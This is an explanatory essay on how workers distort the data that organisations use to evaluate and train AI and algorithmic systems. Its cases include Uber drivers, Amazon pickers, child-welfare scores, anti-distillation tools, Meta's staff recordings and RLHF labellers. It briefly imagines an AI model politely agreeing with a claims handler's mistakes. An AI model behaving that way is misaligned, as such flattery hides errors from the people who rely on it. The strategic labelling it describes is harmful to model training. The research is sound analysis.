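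### The salespeople who pretended

Workers who do oppose a system can inflate the record of its use too. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened when workers did this at a large telecoms company. It is based on a two-year ethnography, a study in which researchers closely follow people at work.

The company had about 100 account managers who sold to other businesses. They relied on knowing their customers, whom they took to lunch and to sporting events, and they even kept track of their family lives. The company then brought in data scientists, who knew little about selling but had built algorithms to find sales opportunities in large sets of past data. The account managers thought little of this. They said they were using the algorithms and went on selling as they always had, which is symbolic compliance. (Pachidi and colleagues call it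 "symbolic conformity".)

The data scientists had their own reasons to make the project look good. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), they hid how little the account managers used the algorithms and declared the new approach a great success. Both groups were now giving management the same false impression, though they wanted opposite things. Management concluded that the technology worked and introduced it fully, and the account managers eventually lost their jobs.

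The account managers presumably expected the fashion to pass, but by pretending to use the new system, they helped create the evidence for replacing them. If they had refused openly, management would have had to explain why its experienced salespeople wouldn't use it. A study of one company can't show whether that would have saved their jobs. But it does show how a false record of use can lead to a decision that suits neither the people who created the record nor, perhaps, the organisation, which made the change without real evidence that the new way of selling was better.

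Management's reasoning would have been weak even if the account managers had really used the algorithm, because people can use a tool every day without selling any more. Their pretence made it weaker still. Any sales they made in this period came largely from their old methods, such as client lunches, so a director who credited those sales to the algorithm would have been mistaken.

### Work outside the logs

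At least a fifth of the employees in Writer's 2025 survey admitted to using shadow AI, which keeps both uses and failures out of the log. If a chatbot on the claims handler's phone gets an applicant's income wrong, the agency has no record of the error.

A claims handler who finds a mistake in the approved system loses a few minutes by reporting it. If she finds one in a forbidden chatbot, reporting it means admitting she broke the rules, and she might face discipline, so the sensible thing for her is to correct it and say nothing. If she misses it, it goes into the claim under her name. A quality team that finds it later may blame her, or the approved system, which had nothing to do with it.

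The effect on the recorded failure rate depends on which uses go unlogged. The original log had 50 failures in 10,000 uses. If handlers move a random 4,000 of those uses to private chatbots, the log will show about 30 failures in 6,000 uses. The rate is still about 5 per 1,000, although the agency no longer sees two-fifths of its AI use.

The selection is unlikely to be random, because people tend to look for another tool when the one they have does a task badly. Suppose that the 4,000 are the difficult claims, on which the approved system would have failed 40 times. The log then shows 10 failures in 6,000 uses, or about 1.7 per 1,000. The system looks three times as reliable as before because staff have stopped giving it the work it does badly. The agency's director might well decide to extend it to more difficult claims.

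These numbers are invented, and surveys of shadow AI don't provide real ones. The end of tokenmaxxing could also lead employees to do more work where their employers can't see it. LeadDev reports that a Microsoft executive warned divisions that they would get targets for their AI use and could face restrictions. An engineer who reaches a usage limit halfway through a job has an obvious reason to finish it on a personal account.

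### Failures that nobody reports

Hospitals offer the best evidence of how much harm staff can leave unreported, because government inspectors have independently counted the harm there. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) first did this for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Physicians reviewed a national sample of patients discharged in October 2008 and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events.

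HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of harmful events, although all 189 hospitals that answered had such a system. The seriousness of an event made little difference to whether staff reported it. They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, and the unreported ones included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners. The true capture rate may have been somewhat higher, since the inspectors asked for reports about two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost or withheld them.

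HHS OIG's July 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, repeated the exercise with patients discharged ten years after the first group.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Where a record could be | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting or any other surveillance system |
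| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* treats the fall from 86% to 49% as an improvement. Some of it may be, but the second study counted more kinds of record. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* notes that hospitals most often captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). Neither method depends on a nurse deciding to fill in a form. The 2012 figure is therefore the better guide to what an organisation learns when it relies on its staff to report problems.

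Hardly any of this underreporting looks like resistance. In 2012, hospital administrators thought that staff had not seen 62% of all the events as something to report, often because there was no obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported, and the administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed somebody else would report them. A nurse who had kept quiet for fear of blame might have given a different explanation. Even so, most harm can go unrecorded without anyone trying to mislead.

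The harms that staff do report are also a skewed sample. In the 2012 sample, they had reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 catheter-related harms. A fall is sudden and obvious, whereas an infection develops over days and can seem like bad luck. Claims handlers' reports of AI failures would probably be skewed in much the same way. They would tell the technical team about a crash within minutes, but they might miss that the system is slightly too strict with people who have two part-time jobs, because each refusal would look plausible on its own.

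A legal duty to report doesn't ensure that events are reported. In the later study, hospitals had captured 94 events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to the authorities, and they reported 5, according to Fierce Healthcare. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* also lists a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that put residents in hospital with major injuries.

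### Unreported AI errors

There seems to be no equivalent study of AI, in which inspectors find a system's errors themselves and then check how many the staff reported. The closest evidence on how workers report faulty software comes from *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records. These systems are not AI, but the physicians' habits are probably relevant. They preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about an incident rather than the IT department or the formal reporting system. The staff on a ward may therefore all know about a fault that is not recorded in the hospital's data.

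Public databases of AI incidents can't fill the gap, because they depend heavily on the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies tell their investors, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) found that excessively polite AI had caused only 0.4% of the incidents it studied, but cautioned that such incidents may not be newsworthy. For example, an assistant could politely agree with a claims handler's mistake every day without a journalist hearing of it.

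Researchers know little about how to get more reports from the people who see these failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds limited work on supporting voluntary reporting, such as how to help people who lack the technical knowledge to describe what went wrong. Fear of retaliation can also keep workers quiet, whatever they think of the AI.

Workers who dislike a system may report more of its failures than anyone else, since each report counts against it. This makes it risky to compare teams by their reports. Suppose two offices use the same AI on similar claims. Staff in the first are content with it and report 14% of its failures, the same share of patient harm that the hospitals reported. Staff in the second want to get rid of it and report every failure. The second office will show about seven times as many failures, and its managers will probably suspect exaggeration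 even though its figures are accurate.

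## Inputs that workers shape to change the result

False inputs distort the record of an AI system, as filler use does, but they also change its decisions about real cases. The housing-benefit system relies mostly on the income, rent and rental history that the claims handler types in. If she fills a gap in the rental history with plausible dates, the system will work correctly but base its recommendation on a false history. An engineer who reruns the claim will get the same recommendation and find nothing wrong with the software.

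Workers also supply inputs through their behavior. Software that manages people uses data on where they are, whether they are logged in and how long they take over each task, all of which they can change by acting differently. The resulting data may be accurate but misinterpreted. For example, a ride-hailing company can count the logged-in drivers correctly but underestimate how many are willing to drive, because dozens more are waiting nearby with the app closed.

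Most research on inputs that workers shape concerns software that sets their pay or next task, which gives them an obvious reason to learn how the inputs work.

### Drivers who log off together

Uber's "surge pricing" raises fares where passengers outnumber drivers. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) studied how Uber drivers regain autonomy from the software. They found that drivers guessed how the software worked, resisted it, gamed it and switched to other platforms. According to *Uber drivers are gaming the system*, the University of Warwick's August 2017 account of the research, they interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from an online forum. In some posts, drivers urged one another to stay logged off until the surge began, and one claimed that this happened every week.

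In such a case, the pricing software would be working as designed, since few drivers really are logged in. But the research relies on what drivers said and has no price data, so it can't show how often the tactic worked or what it cost passengers.

Most of the drivers also used rival platforms such as Lyft and took whichever ride came first. A driver who disappears from Uber's count may be waiting for a surge, carrying a rival's passenger or having lunch. *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021), a later study that added interviews with Uber executives and engineers, distinguished market-like responses, such as switching platforms, from organisation-like ones, such as striking. Both can reduce the number of drivers online, but they call for quite different reactions from the company.

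*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a larger study published in Information Systems Research, traced how such tactics develop. The researchers collected about 980,000 posts written between 2015 and 2021 on Uber drivers' forums, and narrowed them to 21,047 that mentioned both the management software and some form of resistance. They also held 22 interviews with 18 drivers and discussed their findings with a panel of 15. Because they selected posts that mentioned resistance, the number of posts doesn't show how common resistance is.

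*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* finds that drivers repeatedly reassess how much control they have, look for ways to gain more and then act. Their actions fall into self-optimising, distancing and confronting practices, and drivers differ in whether they have the knowledge and contacts to attempt them. One full-time driver's income dropped when Uber cut its fares. He noticed that others were still earning well and learned how from online groups, which drivers kept private because they believed the companies were reading the public forums. He began timing his log-ins to catch surges, and for a while this brought in a decent income. Then Uber changed the system, the tactic stopped working, and he trained for another job and gave up driving.

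His tactical absences and his eventual departure would look the same in Uber's data, because in both cases he was not logged in. An analyst who had learned to dismiss such absences as gaming could easily miss when the company really was losing drivers.

### Warehouse work games

Employees in conventional jobs also shape the data about themselves. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research into Amazon's American warehouses. Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people, each from a different warehouse. She had no access to the buildings, so the study describes what workers said they did.

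Amazon's software measures the time between a worker's scans of items, shelves and containers, and calculates an hourly rate. Workers whose rate is too low risk discipline or dismissal. Workers in the online communities described an expected rate of just over 200 items an hour for new pickers, who collect goods from the shelves, and 420 in peak season.

To raise their rates, some workers scanned items in a different order from the one the software assumed, which made their work look faster than it was. Others handled small items first or found ways to avoid slow assignments, which the system then gave to somebody else. Avoiding a slow assignment distorts both workers' records, because the one who avoids it looks faster than the one who gets it, even if they work equally hard.

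The workers called these methods "tricks", but some may have improved the work. One picker said that without them, people had to keep making the same trips back and forth because they were following the computer's instructions. A manager can't tell from a rising rate alone whether a worker has found a better way to do the job or only a way to raise the measured rate.

Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as "work games", a term from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory in the 1970s. His coworkers there treated beating the quota as a game, which made tedious work bearable but also got them to produce more for the employer. The warehouse workers likewise subverted the measurement while appearing to comply with it. Cheon and Erickson think Amazon is unlikely to stop the tricks, since most of them serve its interest in high rates.

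The warehouse workers inflated their recorded output to keep their jobs, unlike Roy's operators, who held theirs down. If an employer bases next year's target on the inflated figures, it may demand a pace that nobody can reach without the same tricks.

Managers also changed the data. The software sometimes recorded workers as idle when a conveyor had stopped or a scanner had logged them out, and managers could correct these errors if they believed the workers' explanations. One interviewee said managers hid hours in the system to make output per hour look better. Someone checking the data later would need to know which edits removed errors and which added them.

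### Scores that set foster parents' pay

The closest parallel to the housing-benefit office is a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families and 1,300 children. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues studied the agency for eight months, observing 55 meetings and interviewing 20 staff members (*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, 2021).

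The state required its caseworkers to use a scoring algorithm called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). A caseworker scores a foster child's needs and recent behaviour, and the algorithm helps staff plan services and recommends a level of foster care. The state had also started using it to decide how much to pay foster parents, with higher payments for children with greater mental health needs.

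When foster parents thought the payment was too low, caseworkers changed the scores until the algorithm produced a higher payment. One supervisor said staff were "kind of pressured into scoring children higher". Of the 20 people interviewed, 18 were frustrated by how inflexible the algorithm was. For many caseworkers, gaming it seemed the only way left to use their own judgement.

Caseworkers who exaggerated a child's needs may well have been acting in the child's interest. They repeated the assessment every six months, so foster parents who helped a child recover could see their payments fall. If the foster parents then gave up the placement, the child would have to move again, which can cause further emotional and behavioural problems.

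The scores were still false, and the agency used them for more than pay. A score raised to keep a foster family could also point towards treatment the child didn't need. It could make a successful placement look like a failure, because the child's recorded needs would stay high even as they got better. An analyst who used these data to compare foster homes might give some of the best ones low ratings.

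This is directed error, since caseworkers were nearly always under pressure to score higher. Half of those interviewed said that new caseworkers learned to game the algorithm from colleagues and from experience, so the habit could outlast the people who started it. Even an honest caseworker's scores might be too high, because heavy workloads meant that caseworkers often spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial reason to exaggerate. Saxena and colleagues did not measure how many scores were false or by how much, so it is unclear how much the agency's overall figures were distorted.

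The agency's leaders used another tool, in which a team discusses a case and scores it in seven areas. They refused to combine those scores into a single index because they believed staff are more likely to manipulate an assessment when something depends on a single number.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this behaviour as "strategic classification", where classification means sorting cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model with an example about school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But if parents learn that the school does this, they can buy books that nobody reads.

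The model is a game with two players. The decision-maker publishes a rule, f, which gives each person +1 for a favourable decision and –1 for an unfavourable one. A person with features x can then change them to x' at a cost of c(x, x'). The person does so if the gain is greater than the cost:

f(x') – f(x) > c(x, x')

A favourable decision raises a person's payoff from –1 to +1, so people change their features whenever they can get one at a cost below 2. The decision-maker succeeds to the extent that people get the decision their original features deserved.

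Suppose the housing-benefit system clears a claim if the file documents the applicant's rent for at least 20 of the past 24 months, and otherwise starts a fraud investigation. Assume 20 months is the right standard. There are 120 claims, ten for each number of documented months from 13 to 24. The handler values avoiding an investigation at 2, and the effort and risk of getting caught at 0.5 for each month she invents.

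| Months really documented | Claims | Cost of reaching 20 | What the handler enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 16 | 40 | 2 or more | The true number |
| 17 | 10 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 18 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 19 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 20 to 24 | 50 | 0 | The true number |

The system should clear 50 claims, but it clears 80. The agency could respond by raising the threshold to 23 months. A claim with 19 real months would then need four invented ones, which would cost 2 and no longer be worthwhile. Handlers could still get claims with 20, 21 or 22 months through by inventing the rest. The system would then clear the right 50 claims, but 30 of them would contain false dates, as many as before.

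The stricter rule also harms claimants whose handlers are honest. If half the handlers refuse to invent anything, 15 sound claims will go to a fraud investigation. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the people who change the features are also the ones the decision is about, whereas workers in the benefits office and the child-welfare agency change other people's features. A housing applicant, for example, might later have to explain rental dates that the handler made up.

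Finding the best rule is harder when people can change many features, some more easily than others. For simple cost structures, such as the price of extra books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets as close to the best possible result as the decision-maker likes. For cost structures in general, they show that even getting close is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a rule that is merely better than its close alternatives can be just as impractical, unless two classes of problems, P and PLS, are equal, which is widely doubted. These results describe the worst cases, and an agency with one threshold could do the calculation. Its practical difficulty is that it doesn't know how burdensome each handler would find it to change an input. Some would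 only spend a few minutes typing, while others would feel guilty.

Hardt and colleagues argue that employers can't rely on keeping the rule secret, because it may leak and people can often work it out from the decisions. Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) draws on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user to study freelancers on a platform that rated them with an opaque algorithm. They couldn't identify what it rewarded, so some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited their activity on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they needed the platform for work and whether their scores had fallen. Secrecy kept them from aiming at a known target, but being rated still changed how they behaved. A freelancer who accepts fewer jobs to protect a score also gives the platform less evidence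 for calculating it.

Secrecy is even less suitable when the worker is supposed to oversee the AI, because the EU AI Act expects overseers to understand the system's limits. An overseer who knows the threshold is 20 months can notice when the system applies it unfairly, but she also knows what to enter to get the result she wants.

### Whether the world changed or the workers did

Organisations often monitor an AI system's inputs, because a model built for one kind of case may perform badly on another. When the inputs shift, someone has to work out why. An agency may need to update its system if benefit applicants really have more complete rental histories than before, but if handlers are inventing the histories, an update based on the new data would make the inventions part of the system's baseline for a normal claim.

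Gaming can shift the average only slightly. In the example with a 20-month threshold, it raises the average number of documented months from 18.5 to 19, which a monitoring team could easily ignore. The distribution is much more revealing, with no claims at 17, 18 or 19 months and 40 at exactly 20. This pattern shows that people are responding to the threshold, but it doesn't prove that anyone made anything up. A diligent handler with an applicant at 18 months might ask for two more receipts and get them, and if all her colleagues did the same, the figures would be identical. The team would have to check the documents to find out whether the claims are honest.

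In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) examined how companies handle this uncertainty. They interviewed 17 current and former managers, most of them twice, from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers said they often discovered couriers' tactics by luck, or a week or two late, because a few odd transactions are hard to see among so many. They usually noticed a result they couldn't explain, such as a courier completing too many orders in a short time. Sometimes they noticed a tactic only after couriers across a whole market had adopted it.

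The managers then had to guess at the cause, and they considered a fault in their own system, an unintended effect of a new incentive, and collusion between couriers and restaurants. To check whether a courier had been at a restaurant, one manager compared the reported location with the phone's Wi-Fi and mobile signals. Another would ask the restaurant, whose answer did not come through the courier's app.

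One manager said that if couriers went on strike without warning, the company might assume that a competitor was paying more and that "everybody went there". A company that made this mistake might raise pay and end the strike without learning why couriers were striking, or dismiss the strike as a temporary change in the market.

The platforms changed their systems once they had identified a tactic. One introduced a two-digit code to confirm that a courier had handed over the food, because some couriers marked undelivered orders as delivered. A manager said that the rate of such cases fell from about 2% to a tenth of that as use of the code increased. The same company also capped the fee for an order, because couriers had learned to reject offers until the fee rose. These changes affected every courier, including those who had never gamed the system, and the code made deliveries take longer.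 Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit gaps in a system may end up helping the platform close them. The managers still called it a game of cat and mouse, so a month with few detected cases could mean that couriers had stopped or that they had found a new tactic.

Organisations can also knowingly leave distorted data uncorrected. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of fraud, but nobody cared because the business was growing. Another said that the fraud team's targets conflicted with those of the country managers, who wanted growth. Similarly, a director at the benefits agency who has promised faster approvals might have little reason to ask why so many applicants can document exactly 20 months of rent.

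## Demonstrations, labels and ratings

A made-up rental date changes the decision on one claim, but if engineers also train the system on the handler's work, what she enters, corrects or leaves out can affect thousands of other claims. Engineers need this kind of training data most for the parts of a job that nobody has written down, and often the only people who can provide it are those whose jobs the system might take over.

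The claims handler could teach the housing-benefit system in four ways, and a reluctant handler could spoil each of them.

| What she supplies | What engineers do with it | How she could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration, such as a recording of her screen while she settles a claim | Train a model to copy the steps | Save the difficult claims for when the recorder is off |
| A written procedure | Put it in a file that the AI reads before it acts | Leave out the exceptions |
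| A label, such as "approve" on an old claim | Train the system on it, or test the system against it | Answer carelessly or wrongly |
| A rating or correction of an output | Train the model to prefer the better output | Mark good outputs down, or leave bad ones uncorrected |

### How one correction spreads

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows one correction through a customer-support department. An AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply, and a worker replaces it with one that grants the customer an approved hardship exception. The software stores both versions along with the worker's name. A quality team reviews the change and turns it into a model answer, which the assistant can look up when a similar request comes in. Engineers can also pair the rejected reply with the corrected one and train the model to prefer the second. The company may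 later build the result into the assistant's successor.

While a correction is still an example answer in a file, a manager can open it, see who wrote it and delete it. Training spreads its effect across the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and nobody can then separate that effect from those of other people's corrections. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that deleting logs after ninety days does little to remove their effect on a model that engineers trained on them in week two. They are concerned with workers who leave and want their expertise back, but an employer who discovers a year later that some of the corrections were false faces the same difficulty, and may have to retrain the model without them.

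Employers can gain considerably from good data. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 support workers in which an AI assistant trained on successful workers' conversations raised productivity by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled workers gained most, so the successful workers had in effect helped their competitors by supplying the training data.

### Why it can pay to hold back

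*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) presents an economic model of this. A firm and its workers bargain over pay in two periods. In the first, each worker decides how much knowledge, k, to reveal in work that the firm records. The firm trains an AI system on the records, and the system's quality, α(k), rises with k. If the firm and a worker can't agree on pay in the second period, the firm can still produce α(k) without her. The more she revealed, the less the firm loses if she leaves, so the less it has to pay her to stay. The firm can't demand her full knowledge in a contract because it doesn't know what she knows.

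As a simplified example, suppose that the claims handler's full knowledge produces work worth 100 a year, and that she and the agency split evenly whatever her presence adds. An AI trained on her records can produce 60% of what she revealed in the first year. She can hide half of what she knows without anyone noticing. In the second year she hides nothing, because no later negotiation depends on what she reveals.

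| | Her pay, year 1 | Her pay, year 2 | Her total | Agency's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| AI; she reveals everything | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| AI; she hides half and the agency doesn't expect it | 50 | 35 | 85 | 65 |
| AI; she hides half and the agency expects it | 25 | 35 | 60 | 90 |

If she reveals everything, the AI alone can produce 60 in the second year. Her presence adds only 40, and she gets half of that, which is 20. Hiding half raises her second-year pay to 35. Her first-year pay doesn't depend on what she reveals, so she gains by hiding, no matter what the agency expects. An agency that expects her to hide pays her less from the start, and both sides end up poorer than they would have been without the AI. Cullen and colleagues show that this can happen under some conditions. In those cases, a firm would do better to make a convincing promise not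 to train AI on its workers' data.

A handler can have this incentive to withhold knowledge without disliking AI or her employer, but she must know something that her colleagues don't. In the model, workers' contributions are substitutes, so if forty handlers all know the same rule, one handler's silence hardly protects her because the AI can learn the rule from the others. The incentive should therefore be strongest for rare knowledge, such as how to deal with an unusual claim. The model covers only withholding. Supplying false labels is riskier because somebody may catch the handler doing it, while it's hard to prove that she knew more than she wrote down.

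Cullen and colleagues also tested whether workers hold back once they know about AI training. They recruited American workers through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys. Half watched a video explaining that employers can train AI on records of people's work, and the other half watched a similar video without that information. In the 2025 version, with 1,039 participants, those who learned about the training said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to withhold documentation of their work.

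What people say they would do is weak evidence, but a later version of the study tested a real choice. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the March 2026 version offered its 971 participants a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data. Of those who had seen the explanation about AI training, 41% turned the money down, compared with 25% of the others.

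Professionals in a smaller experiment were more willing to share. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, gave 61 people who worked in management, sales, marketing or human resources a realistic problem from their own field, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager. Participants wrote what they would do and why, then discussed it with two simulated coworkers. A language model extracted reusable knowledge from their answers and discussions. When the researchers asked whether an organisation could reuse the material, 30 of 31 people agreed to reuse by human professionals and 23 of 30 to reuse by AI systems.

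About three-quarters of the 30 participants were willing to teach the AI, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from 59% to 88%. Those who agreed were less willing to share their conversations than their finished work or written reasoning. Participants worried about sensitive information and whether an AI would understand the context.

Both experiments measured refusal, which an employer can see, so they don't show whether people hand over worse material while appearing to cooperate. Most of the professionals in Song and colleagues' experiment apparently didn't realise during the task that the study was about sharing knowledge with AI, so they had little reason to give worse answers on purpose. Employees whose manager has told them the purpose in advance may have more reason to do so.

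### "Correct but useless" files in China

Chinese office workers were in that position in 2026. Some employers wanted staff to put their experience into "skills", which are packages of written instructions and examples that an AI agent reads before it does a particular kind of job. This became known as skill distillation. *CounterPersona* (2026) explains that distillation here means extracting workflows and rules of thumb into reusable files, whereas AI researchers usually use the word for training one model on another's behaviour. These files don't change the model itself.

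The argument became heated over a tool called colleague.skill. The South China Morning Post reports that its developer, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old in Shanghai, built it on a whim in under four hours. It was meant for cases where a colleague had quit and left behind a heap of neglected documents. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026), a technical paper on the tool, describes software that gathers a person's work documents and review comments, looks in them for evidence of what the person can do and how they think and communicate, and writes the findings to a structured text file. Users can later revise the file by recording corrections. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that people soon began using the tool to "refine" their colleagues, to Zhou's discomfort.

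Within a week, Deng Xiaoxian, a developer with a legal background, released anti-distillation.skill. Workers can run it on documents their managers have requested for AI training before handing them over. The tool replaces the important insights with what a Caixin article republished by Global Neighbours calls "correct but useless nonsense", and saves the real version as a private backup. Users can choose how much to remove. The lightest setting keeps about 80% of the content and the heaviest about 40%, according to BestHub's *When a Colleague Is Cloned into an AI*. In one example, the original file describes a worker who, when pressed for progress, tells people the work is nearly done and then goes silent. In the cleaned version, he has the matter in hand and will share any progress.

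Caixin describes another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, which identifies the skills that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgement, so that workers can keep those to themselves and hand over the standard procedures. The economic model predicts that a sensible worker would do something similar.

A file like this would make the AI that uses it harder to oversee. Suppose the claims handler knows that applicants with two part-time jobs often send only one payslip, so the AI should ask for the other before it judges their income. The washed version would tell the AI only to check that the income evidence is complete. An auditor would find nothing false in the file, but the AI would keep refusing people with two jobs, and the engineers might spend weeks adjusting the model when the problem is a sentence missing from the file.

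But an empty file doesn't prove that anyone held back. Experts often can't put everything they do into words, and a busy one may write down only the obvious steps. A handler with twenty years of experience and little time to describe it might produce much the same document as one who used the anti-distillation tool.

There is little evidence that anyone has used these tools at work. Deng's tool attracted more than 4 million views within four days, but BestHub counted just over 800 stars for it on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Colleague.skill got nearly 8,000 stars in seven days according to BestHub, and nearly 15,000 within days according to Caixin. A star is a one-click bookmark, so none of these figures shows how many people ran either program on real work documents. None of the accounts identifies an employee who gave a washed file to an employer, or an AI that performed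 worse because of one. The low star count for Deng's tool doesn't mean that few workers make their documents vague, because anyone can do that without special software.

There is a little more evidence of what employers did. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong where staff found themselves talking to an AI trained on the habits and conversations of a colleague who had resigned. A software engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle told Caixin that the team's experience had gone into AI skills for reviewing code. These are single workplaces, and The World of Chinese (2026) reports that some people consider the threat from colleague.skill overblown. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) raises a further problem for oversight, which is that people may mistake a skill's output for the judgement of the person it imitates,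 who usually has little ability to correct it. A former employee who sees the clone giving bad advice may also not want to help.

### Meta's recordings of its own staff

An employer can record workers directly instead of relying on what they choose to write down. Meta tried this in April 2026 with the Model Capability Initiative. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted AI agents to learn how people use computers, including how they choose from drop-down menus. It said it would not use the data in performance reviews.

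Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote in a memo that agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed, reviewed and helped improve them. When asked, he said there was no way to opt out on a company laptop. That week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

On 12 May, employees at several American offices found flyers in meeting rooms and toilets and at vending machines. The flyers described the programme as an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and promoted a petition, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). British colleagues had begun a drive to join a union.

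Meta made some concessions in early June. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that staff could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. More than 1,500 had signed the petition by then. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for permanent exclusion.

On 22 June, Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported that Meta was halting the programme because an engineer had discovered that employees across the company could access sensitive recordings, including private conversations. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), in mid-September the programme was suspended but not cancelled, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed.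 The petition had passed 1,800 signatures, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

The timing suggests that the security failure stopped the recording, since weeks of protest had won only the pauses and the exemptions.

Meta also assigned some of its engineers to produce training material. WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026) is the original report on Applied AI, a unit of about 6,500 engineers and product managers that Meta formed in March to support its AI researchers. The unit's work included writing puzzles and coding problems to train Meta's models, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Literally the Gulag'*. Three current employees anonymously told WIRED that dissatisfaction was widespread with how Meta had assembled the unit and with the drudgery of the work. One compared it to the gulag. On a call open to thousands of staff, somebody interrupted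 to insult an executive. Even Bosworth called the reorganisation "atrocious", according to Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026).

These reports show that employees objected, but none includes a measure of the quality of the recordings or the puzzles, so they don't show that Meta's data got worse. The puzzles would also have been easier to spoil than the recordings. To corrupt a recording of her own mouse movements, an employee would have to work badly for hours and still finish her work. Gaps in the recordings were more likely, because employees could pause the recorder for awkward tasks or move private business to their own phones, but Meta probably didn't need most of that material. Somebody who resents writing puzzles can easily write dull ones, though a resentful software engineer may still write better coding problems than a willing contractor with less experience.

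### Labels that come from a chatbot

The best measurements of how labels and written answers change come from online piecework, where workers usually want to finish quickly and few object to the AI. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model to do it.

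In a larger follow-up, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated language model use at about 30% when workers had no instructions either way. Asking workers not to use the models and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. But summaries from language models were good, though rather similar, and summaries contained fewer of the important keywords when the researchers asked workers not to use the models. Language model use is therefore a problem for buyers who need to know what a human would write, but not for those who just need a decent summary.

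Workers also use AI when researchers ask for their opinions. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of their participants on Prolific, the site Cullen and colleagues also used, said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. Researchers often include attention checks, which are simple questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, but these don't reliably catch AI. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys by itself, and it passed 99.8% of them.

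This matters most when an organisation uses the labels to test an AI system. Suppose the benefits agency pays people to label 1,000 old claims, and the system is wrong on 100 of them. If the labellers copy 300 of their answers from a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the system, about 30 of the system's errors will match the labels and count as correct. The measured error rate then falls from 10% to about 7%. Fear of replacement would lead workers to rate the system too low, so an agency with both problems could get a roughly accurate figure by accident.

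Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who lie to get the model they want in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that existing versions of the standard method for training a model on people's ratings reward dishonest ratings, and that in the worst case a single strategic labeller can pull the model arbitrarily far from what would serve everyone best.

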